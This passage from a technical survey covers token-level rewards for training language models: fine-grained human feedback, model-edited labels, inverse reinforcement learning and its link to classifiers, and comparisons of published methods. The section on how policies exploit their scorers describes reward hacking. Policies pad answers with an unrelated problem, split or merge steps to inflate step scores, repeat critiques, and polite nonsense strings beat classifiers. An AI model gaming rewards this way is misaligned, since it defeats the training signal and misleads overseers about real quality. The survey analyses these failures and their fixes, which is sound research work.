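People can provide the marks directly. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers to mark three kinds of error in answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, then trained a separate model to detect each kind.

| Kind of error | Unit that receives the reward |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons |
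| Wrong or unverifiable facts | Sentence |
| Missing information | Whole answer |

For the first two kinds of error, the last token of each unit gets +1 if the model detects no error and −1 if it detects one. The third model scores the whole answer, which accounts for omissions but doesn't locate them. PPO then maximises a weighted sum of the three rewards.

Marking one answer took people about 6 minutes and cost about $1.65 per question, the same as giving preferences over four answers. Writing a full answer took about 15 minutes. GPT-4o's marks for Text2Grad cost between 0.16 and 0.36 cents per example, hundreds of times less than the human marks, though the tasks were different.

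Wu, Hu and colleagues trained one T5-large model, small even at the time, on marked errors and another on preferences. Human evaluators compared 200 pairs of answers. They rated the model trained on marked errors better overall in 30.5% of pairs and worse in 24.5%, with the rest tied. That difference of 12 answers could easily be chance. The difference in completeness was clearer, with that model's answer rated more complete in 19.5% of pairs and less complete in 9.5%. It also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text.

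This comparison changes two things, because the marks record both where an error is and what type it is. Separate rewards for each type had a large effect of their own. When Wu, Hu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 words or tokens (the paper doesn't give the unit), and the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Training with one combined score for each sentence would have shown how much location contributes.

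Their second experiment varied only the timing of the rewards. It used an existing toxicity classifier to reward GPT-2 for the change in toxicity after each sentence, as in the prefix-difference methods of the last section. The average worst-case toxicity was 0.081, compared with 0.130 with a single reward for the whole text. This result supports giving rewards earlier, but the experiment used no new human marks.

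CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, also found that marking text added little time, in their case for longer answers. Annotators took 419 seconds to compare two answers, and 455 seconds to compare them and mark what they liked and disliked. Llama-3.1-8B then rewrote the phrases they had marked as disliked, one at a time, and each rewrite gave a training pair in which the new version was preferred to the previous one. In human comparisons, the model trained on these pairs had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for the model trained on the annotators' ordinary preferences. The intervals were wide, but the difference was statistically significant.

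Researchers still use human feedback in this way. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes training coding agents on tokens labelled positive, neutral or negative from human feedback. One of its methods raises the total probability ratio between the policy and a reference model for positive spans and lowers it for negative ones.

### What the editing model adds

A preference provides at most one bit of information. A revision of an answer can label dozens of tokens, but most of that information comes from the editing model. In TLCR, the human preference determines which answer GPT-4 improves and which better answer it uses as a reference, but GPT-4 chooses what to change. If the rater disliked an answer's tone and GPT-4 changes a fact instead, the tokens stating that fact get the negative labels. In Xu and colleagues' method, the preference only selects the answer to edit, and Text2Grad's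 marks don't require a preference.

Training on many examples partly averages out the editor's random mistakes, but not its consistent ones. Suppose the editor deletes a correct but unusual claim from 30% of the answers that contain it and keeps it in the rest. TLCR's reward for that claim approaches −0.3, and training on more revisions by the same editor makes this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

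Some evidence suggests that GPT-4's edits follow human preferences. TLCR's answers scored an average of 4.13 on a whole-text reward model trained on those preferences, close to the 4.28 for the policy trained directly on that reward model. The fixed-reward version scored only 3.04.

Xu and colleagues assume that every edit improves an answer. People could check this by comparing a sample of originals and revisions. CH-Wang and colleagues are more cautious about their own rewrites, noting that a half-revised answer may be worse than the original because its parts no longer fit together.

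An editor can also use evidence that the human raters never had. When GPT-4o marks Python code for Text2Grad, for example, it receives the test results and any error message. Its marks are then based partly on how the program behaved, which is more reliable evidence than GPT-4o's opinion alone.

### Agreement with human marks

The best test of inferred token labels would compare them with marks that people made independently on the same texts. None of the three papers on model-made labels reports this comparison, though related measurements are available.

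| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| TLCR's classifier with labels from GPT-4's edits | 81.4% of tokens |
| Text2Grad's poor phrases with GPT-4o's | 46% to 84% of marked tokens correct, 22% to 71% of GPT-4o's found |
| People checking Text2Grad's marks | 82% to 94% accepted |
| Two people, irrelevant or repetitive text | 83% of sentence parts |
| Two people, factual errors | 92% of sentences |
| Several people, exact phrases they liked or disliked | Negligible |

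The 81.4% accuracy that Yoon and colleagues report shows only that their classifier learned to imitate GPT-4's labels, though they describe it as evidence of alignment with human preferences. They also don't report the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, which matters if most tokens are neutral.

For Text2Grad, three people checked 100 examples per task. Their acceptance rate was highest for code and lowest for open-ended questions, where they accepted 82% of the marks. On those questions, fewer than half of the tokens that the trained model marked as poor matched GPT-4o's selection. Accepting a reasonable mark is easier than finding the same one independently, and the two results can both be true if an answer has many phrases that someone could fairly criticise.

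The same reasoning may explain the last row of the table. CH-Wang and colleagues note that their annotators didn't have to mark every problem and might have agreed with one another's marks if asked. People agree much more when the question is specific and the unit is fixed in advance. Wu, Hu and colleagues also found that exact boundaries varied, so they gave rewards for sentences and parts of sentences. A token-level label is therefore more precise than the human judgement it is supposed to predict.

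Wang and colleagues compared how human and model marks affect training. On summarization, the policy trained with human feedback reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.286, almost the same as the 0.291 with GPT-4o's marks. Replacing people with GPT-4o seems not to have made the summaries worse, at least as measured by overlap with reference summaries.

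## How inverse reinforcement learning and classifier approximations differ

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and classification both learn from text by comparing two groups. IRL compares human texts with texts from a generator and infers a reward that explains the human ones. A toxicity classifier compares toxic comments with civil ones. A classifier trained to separate human texts from the generator's can recover the IRL reward exactly if it accounts for how likely the generator is to write each text.

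### The IRL reward inside a classifier

Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of human and generated answers to a prompt. A text $y$ has probability $p(y)$ among the human answers and $q(y)$ among the generated ones. The share of its copies that people wrote is $p/(p+q)$, and cross-entropy loss is lowest when the classifier outputs exactly that share:

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y) + q(y)} .$$

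Its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "human" divided by the probability of "generated", are therefore

$$\log \frac{D^*(y)}{1 - D^*(y)} = \log p(y) - \log q(y) .$$

When the reward is the classifier's log-odds, it depends on the generator as well as on human writing. If "The food was not bad" makes up 2% of human answers and 1% of generated ones, the classifier's ideal output is 0.67 and the log-odds are 0.69. If the generator improves until it also writes the sentence 2% of the time, the log-odds fall to zero, even though the human answers haven't changed.

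Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed how to remove the dependence. A language model can compute $q(y)$, so the classifier doesn't need to learn it. They subtract it just before the final sigmoid:

$$D_\phi(y) = \sigma\bigl(R_\phi(y) - \log Z - \log q(y)\bigr).$$

Only $R_\phi$ and the constant $\log Z$ remain to be learned. Setting the classifier's log-odds equal to the ideal log-odds gives $p(y) = \exp(R_\phi(y))/Z$, which is the maximum-entropy IRL formula.

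Finn and colleagues also prove that the two methods agree during training. The $Z$ that minimises the classifier's loss is an importance-sampling estimate of the sum over all texts, and with that $Z$ the loss has the same gradient as the IRL objective. Half the samples are human-written and half are generated, so no text's weight can exceed twice the average. The weights in Shi et al.'s method have no such limit because all its samples come from the generator.

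On the generator's side, the average log-odds over its own texts are

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R_\phi(y)] + H(q) - \log Z .$$

This is the objective that Shi and colleagues gave their generator. The log-odds therefore already include the entropy bonus. The equivalence doesn't apply to SeqGAN, which uses the probability $D$ as the generator's reward instead. Finn and colleagues point out that SeqGAN's discriminator also doesn't use $q$, even though the generator can compute it. In an ordinary discriminator like this, the IRL reward is implicit and can't be recovered.

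Their paper contains proofs but no experiments, and the idea is hard to apply to long texts. A 1,000-token text might have a log-probability of −300. Unless $R_\phi - \log Z$ is within a few units of that, the classifier's sigmoid output is almost exactly 0 or 1 and provides little information about quality.

### The same link for single tokens

The result extends to tokens if the classifier also trains on prefixes. Given equal numbers of human and generated prefixes of the same length, its ideal log-odds are $\log p(s) - \log q(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the probability that a human text begins with $s$. Subtracting the scores of neighbouring prefixes gives

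$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) = \log p(a_t \mid s_t) - \log q(a_t \mid s_t) .$$

In this ideal case, prefix differences equal probability ratios between a perfect model of human writing and the generator. By the identity from the first section, the first term on the right is also the IRL reward plus a shaping term. *Beyond Imitation* (Li et al.) uses a reward of this form, with the fully fine-tuned model as $p$ and the half-trained one as $q$.

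A classifier trained only on finished texts doesn't provide these token rewards, because its prefix scores can be arbitrary, as Rashid and colleagues proved.

### A polite string of nonsense

Many ready-made classifiers compare two kinds of human text. With equal numbers of civil and toxic comments, the ideal log-odds are

$$\log P(y \mid \text{civil}) - \log P(y \mid \text{toxic}) .$$

This measures which group is more likely to write $y$, but not whether either group is likely to write it. The table gives an example with invented probabilities. Its last column is the maximum-entropy reward learned from civil comments, up to a constant.

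| Text | Probability among civil comments | Probability among toxic comments | Classifier's log-odds | IRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you for your help | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 4.6 | −13.8 |
| You are an idiot | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-6}$ | −6.9 | −20.7 |
| kind lovely thank kind | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-24}$ | 9.2 | −46.1 |

The classifier gives the nonsense string "kind lovely thank kind" a 99.99% probability of being civil, compared with 99.0% for the thank-you. This is correct for the task it was trained on, since anyone who did write that string would probably be a civil commenter. But using this probability as a reward trains the policy to write strings of polite words. IRL ranks the same string last by a wide margin.

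Real classifiers are less predictable because their training data contains few such strings and so barely constrains their scores on them. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) concerns attacks of this kind, but notes that most known cases of reward hacking involve superficial features of meaningful text.

Like a frozen classifier, a learned IRL reward can give nonsense a high score at first, since training lowers the reward only for texts the generator has sampled. But if the generator starts to write nonsense, the next round of IRL training includes it among the negative examples and lowers its reward, while a frozen classifier stays the same.

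### Fluency rewards and drift penalties

A fluency reward, like the one Upadhyay and colleagues used for style transfer, adds the missing information about how likely a text is. Penalizing the policy for diverging from a reference model has a similar effect, because the optimal policy's text probabilities are then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, as in the derivation of DPO.

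Suppose the reference model gives the thank-you a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the nonsense $10^{-20}$, and the reward is the classifier's log-odds. With $\beta = 1$, the thank-you ends up $10^{12}$ times as likely as the nonsense, but with $\beta = 0.1$, the nonsense is a million times as likely as the thank-you. The two are equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.14. Nonsense strings also vastly outnumber sensible sentences, so keeping their combined probability low takes a stronger penalty than keeping this one string rare.

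Limiting the range of the reward also helps. If the reward is the classifier's probability instead of its log-odds, the nonsense's reward is less than 0.01 higher than the thank-you's, and the nonsense overtakes the thank-you only when $\beta$ is below about 0.0003.

For a frozen classifier that separates human text from the reference model's text, one penalty weight is exactly right. The reward is $\log p - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and with a weight of 1 the objective is

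$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\log p - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) .$$

The reference model cancels out, so the best policy writes exactly as people do. Without the penalty, the policy would favor the text with the highest ratio of $p$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, even if people rarely write it.

When the classifier is retrained on the policy's own texts, its log-odds already contain $-\log \pi$. With the same penalty for drifting from the reference model, the optimum becomes a compromise proportional to $\sqrt{p\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers a similar setting, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. It proves that the ideal discriminator's reward is the log-ratio of a text's probability under the teacher to its probability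 under the distribution of negative examples, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. Its training procedure also penalizes drift from a frozen reference model.

### How policies exploit their scorers

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a frozen discriminator with one that is continually retrained. The discriminator scores how closely a student's response resembles a teacher's. When it was frozen after a warm-up period, the student began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that were unlike the teacher's. When retraining continued, the student showed no sign of exploiting it over thousands of steps. This is good evidence for retraining, but the discriminator gave one score per response, so the experiment doesn't show whether token rewards make exploitation worse.

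Rewards for individual steps do create new opportunities. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports three exploits by policies trained with a step-level scorer:

- The policy added a different problem to its answer, and the scorer evaluated that problem instead. Rewards were perfect while test accuracy was close to zero.
- When the reward included the average step score, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. If one step in five is wrong, the average is 0.8. Splitting the correct steps until there are twenty in all raises it to 0.95 without fixing the error.
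- When each correct step earned one divided by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step.

The last two exploits work even if the scorer scores every step correctly, because they depend on how the step rewards are combined. A return-preserving split would prevent them, since the total would equal the score of the finished text regardless of the number of steps. It would not prevent the first exploit, in which the scorer is wrong.

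A policy can also collect step rewards by repeating itself. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and received a process reward for their similarity to human critiques. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The fix was to check for repeated arguments before measuring similarity. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes policies that repeat early steps known to earn partial credit, and uses a reward that subtracts 0.3 when the scorer detects a loop.

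Such rules stop only the exploits that developers have already noticed, whereas a retrained discriminator can respond to new ones. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds such a discriminator to the reward of a chord-generating model, where it works like a fluency reward that adapts to the policy.

Researchers could test whether dense rewards increase exploitation by training two policies on the same frozen scorer, one rewarded at the end of each text and the other at every token, and having people judge the texts throughout training.

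### The seven cases side by side

The table compares the seven approaches from the earlier sections. "Derived" means a formula extracts the token rewards from a model trained for another purpose.

| Approach | Evidence | Negative examples | Reward retrained during policy training? | Token rewards | What the total preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and generator trained in turns | Expert texts, plus a checker in rePIRL | The generator's own texts | Yes | Learned | Ideally, the log-probability of expert text plus a constant | Repeated sampling and a second network |
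| Reward read from an imitator | Expert texts | No separate texts, only the tokens the expert didn't choose | No | Derived | With soft values, the imitator's log-probability plus a constant | Running a frozen language model |
| Rewards fitted to rankings | Rankings of whole texts | Lower-ranked texts | Periodically in Yang et al.'s method | Learned | The ranking, under the chosen sum or average | Rankings and a reward network |
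| Probability ratios | Preferences or right-or-wrong labels | Rejected or wrong texts | No with DPO's ratios, yes in PRIME | Derived | The whole-text reward minus a prompt constant, if the model is optimal | Training and running a second language model |
| Dividing a scorer's verdict | A trained scorer | Those in the scorer's training data | No | Derived | The score, for attention and Shapley splits | Very little for attention, many scorer runs for Shapley values |
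| Differences between prefix scores | A scorer applied to unfinished texts | Those in the scorer's training data | Usually not | Derived | The final score minus the prompt's score | One scorer pass, or many sampled continuations |
| Token classifier on edits or marks | Revised or marked texts | Words the editor removed or criticised | No | Learned | No whole-text score | Editing or marking, and a classifier |

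Learned token rewards aren't necessarily more accurate than derived ones. Zhang's warning about uncalibrated policy ratios also applies to value networks, process reward models and model judges.

### Choosing the negative examples

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, use the classifier link to learn from demonstrations. They consider two measures of the distance between the policy $\pi$ and the demonstrator $p$. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, which penalises the policy for missing things the demonstrator writes, is the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$ penalises the policy for writing things the demonstrator wouldn't. This second measure requires the demonstrator's log-probabilities, which are unknown, but a discriminator's log-odds can be used instead.

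Because adversarial training can be unstable and require a lot of compute, Sun and van der Schaar train the discriminator only once, which makes the choice of training texts crucial. If the demonstrations come from people or a stronger model, the discriminator may learn the demonstrations' formatting and most frequent verbs instead of their quality. The same shortcut problem arose in rePIRL with Claude's solutions.

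| Positive examples | Negative examples | Difference in style, as they rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Initial model's texts | High |
| Demonstrations | Fine-tuned model's texts | Higher |
| Fine-tuned model's texts | Initial model's texts | Low |

They recommend the third pairing, in which both groups of texts come from versions of the same model. The discriminator never trains on the demonstrations, only on texts by a model that learned from them. They expect the second pairing to be the riskiest because the fine-tuned model is already close to the demonstrator in quality, so style accounts for more of the difference between the two.

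In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. GPT-2 learned to give harmless answers and Gemma 2B learned to give helpful ones; both models were small by 2024 standards. Each scorer chose the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. Separate reward models rated the third pairing higher than the other two. GPT-4 then compared the chosen answers with the fine-tuned model's own answers and with those chosen by a scorer trained on human preferences.

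| Comparison | Harmless: win / tie / loss (%) | Helpful: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration scorer against fine-tuned model | 67.7 / 14.7 / 17.6 | 93.2 / 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Preference scorer against fine-tuned model | 48.6 / 26.0 / 25.4 | 94.3 / 3.6 / 2.1 |
| Demonstration scorer against preference scorer | 42.2 / 35.1 / 22.7 | 31.8 / 29.8 / 38.3 |

Sun and van der Schaar conclude that their scorer matches the preference scorer. Their scorer was clearly better on harmlessness and somewhat worse on helpfulness. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, which may have given their scorer an advantage. The test was also easy for a frozen scorer because the fine-tuned model wrote every candidate, whereas reinforcement learning could have led the policy to write more unusual texts.

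The derivation also suggests a simpler alternative. In the recommended pairing, both groups come from language models with known probabilities, so the ideal log-odds are just

$$\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y) - \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y),$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the initial one. Computing this requires no classifier, and the result splits into one term per token. Sun and van der Schaar did not include it among the scorers they compared. A trained classifier might still work better if it learns broad differences between the groups and misses accidental ones.

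*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) points out that Sun and van der Schaar's work does not use joint adversarial training. Its own method trains a reasoning policy and a critic together. The critic learns to tell expert answers from the policy's answers, so the negative examples change as the policy improves.

### Recovering the reward of a detoxified model

IRL can also be used to investigate how a model was trained. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this on models whose reward they knew. They used PPO, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, to train Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to be less toxic. They then tried to recover the reward from the models' behaviour.

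The recovered reward is a linear function of the base model's internal representation of a whole text, so it doesn't assign credit to individual tokens. The positive examples are non-toxic outputs from the trained model, and the negative examples are toxic outputs from the model before that training. The loss widens the gap between their rewards and penalises a pair more heavily when the toxic output has the higher reward.

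On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified toxicity with 84.15% accuracy and an F1 score of 82.36%. The reward recovered from the larger model reached 88.52% and 86.19%. When the original toxicity training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than chance.

Joselowitz and colleagues then used the recovered rewards in a new round of training. The table shows the probability of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, averaged over 15 runs for the models trained with reinforcement learning.

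| Reward used in training | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Original toxicity classifier | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| Recovered reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
| Reward recovered after poor training | 16.51% | 23.60% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the original. The larger model is a weak test because even the original reward lowered its toxicity by only 1.5 points.

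The accuracy figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the original reward. Both recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the original classifier, so neither is an exact copy of it. Because the training pairs contrast toxic and non-toxic text, the method is close to training a new toxicity classifier. A stronger test would add an odd feature to the original reward, such as a penalty on one harmless word, and check whether the recovered reward has it too.

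Different rewards also fitted the behaviour about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each epoch of one 60-epoch training run, and they show eight versions with F1 scores above 0.80. The scales of these versions differed, with some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding civil text. This variety is a problem for someone trying to find out what a model was trained to do, but the researchers consider it a strength because developers can choose the version that suits them.

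A simpler test used one-adjective sentences and varied the number of negative (toxic) examples. Precision was 64% with no toxic examples and peaked at 74% as their number increased. Adding more non-toxic examples instead lowered precision. This suggests that a few informative negatives can be more useful than many similar positives.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, compared IRL with ordinary preference training on the same data. Their network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at each step. It also estimates action values, and a softmax over these gives the next-token probabilities. The training objective has three parts:

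1. It makes the preferred texts likely and the rejected ones unlikely.
2. It keeps the rewards close to a standard normal distribution, which discourages arbitrarily large values.
3. It pulls each reward towards the value of the current token minus the discounted value of the next one.

An extra term makes the reward at the last step higher for preferred texts. The table shows how often each method gave the preferred text the higher reward.

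| Dataset and starting model | Bradley-Terry (%) | Bayesian IRL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers, GPT-2 | 70.02 | 70.27 |
| Harmless answers, BART | 68.96 | 72.30 |
| Helpful answers, GPT-2 | 69.39 | 72.37 |
| Helpful answers, BART | 67.56 | 74.84 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 | 59.27 | 61.79 |
| Summaries, BART | 59.27 | 64.31 |

IRL was more accurate every time, but this made little difference to the policies. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat with PPO on the GPT-2 versions of the rewards and compared the results. On helpful answers, 97.2% of comparisons were ties, and IRL won 1.8% and lost 1.0%. On harmless answers, 81.7% were ties, and wins and losses were almost equal. On summaries, IRL won 18.5% and lost 15.2%. They argue that their method reduces reward hacking, but win rates alone can't show this.

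The reported scores for a version trained only on the preferred texts are better than Bradley-Terry's in five of the six settings, which would be remarkable for a method with no negative examples. But in those five settings the scores match, to two decimal places, those of another variant, which still uses rejected texts in the extra term, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

Cai and colleagues also compared this demonstration-only approach with DPO trained on pairs constructed by Sun and van der Schaar's method. On general instructions, the demonstration-only approach won 57.2% of comparisons and lost 35.9%. On maths, each approach won 44.3%.

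None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rewarding each step. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer in its design because it learns rewards from demonstrations at sparse, interval and dense levels of detail. It then uses the learned reward to train a policy, rank finished answers and locate errors. Locating errors tests how the reward is divided within an answer, which ranking can't test because it uses only the total.
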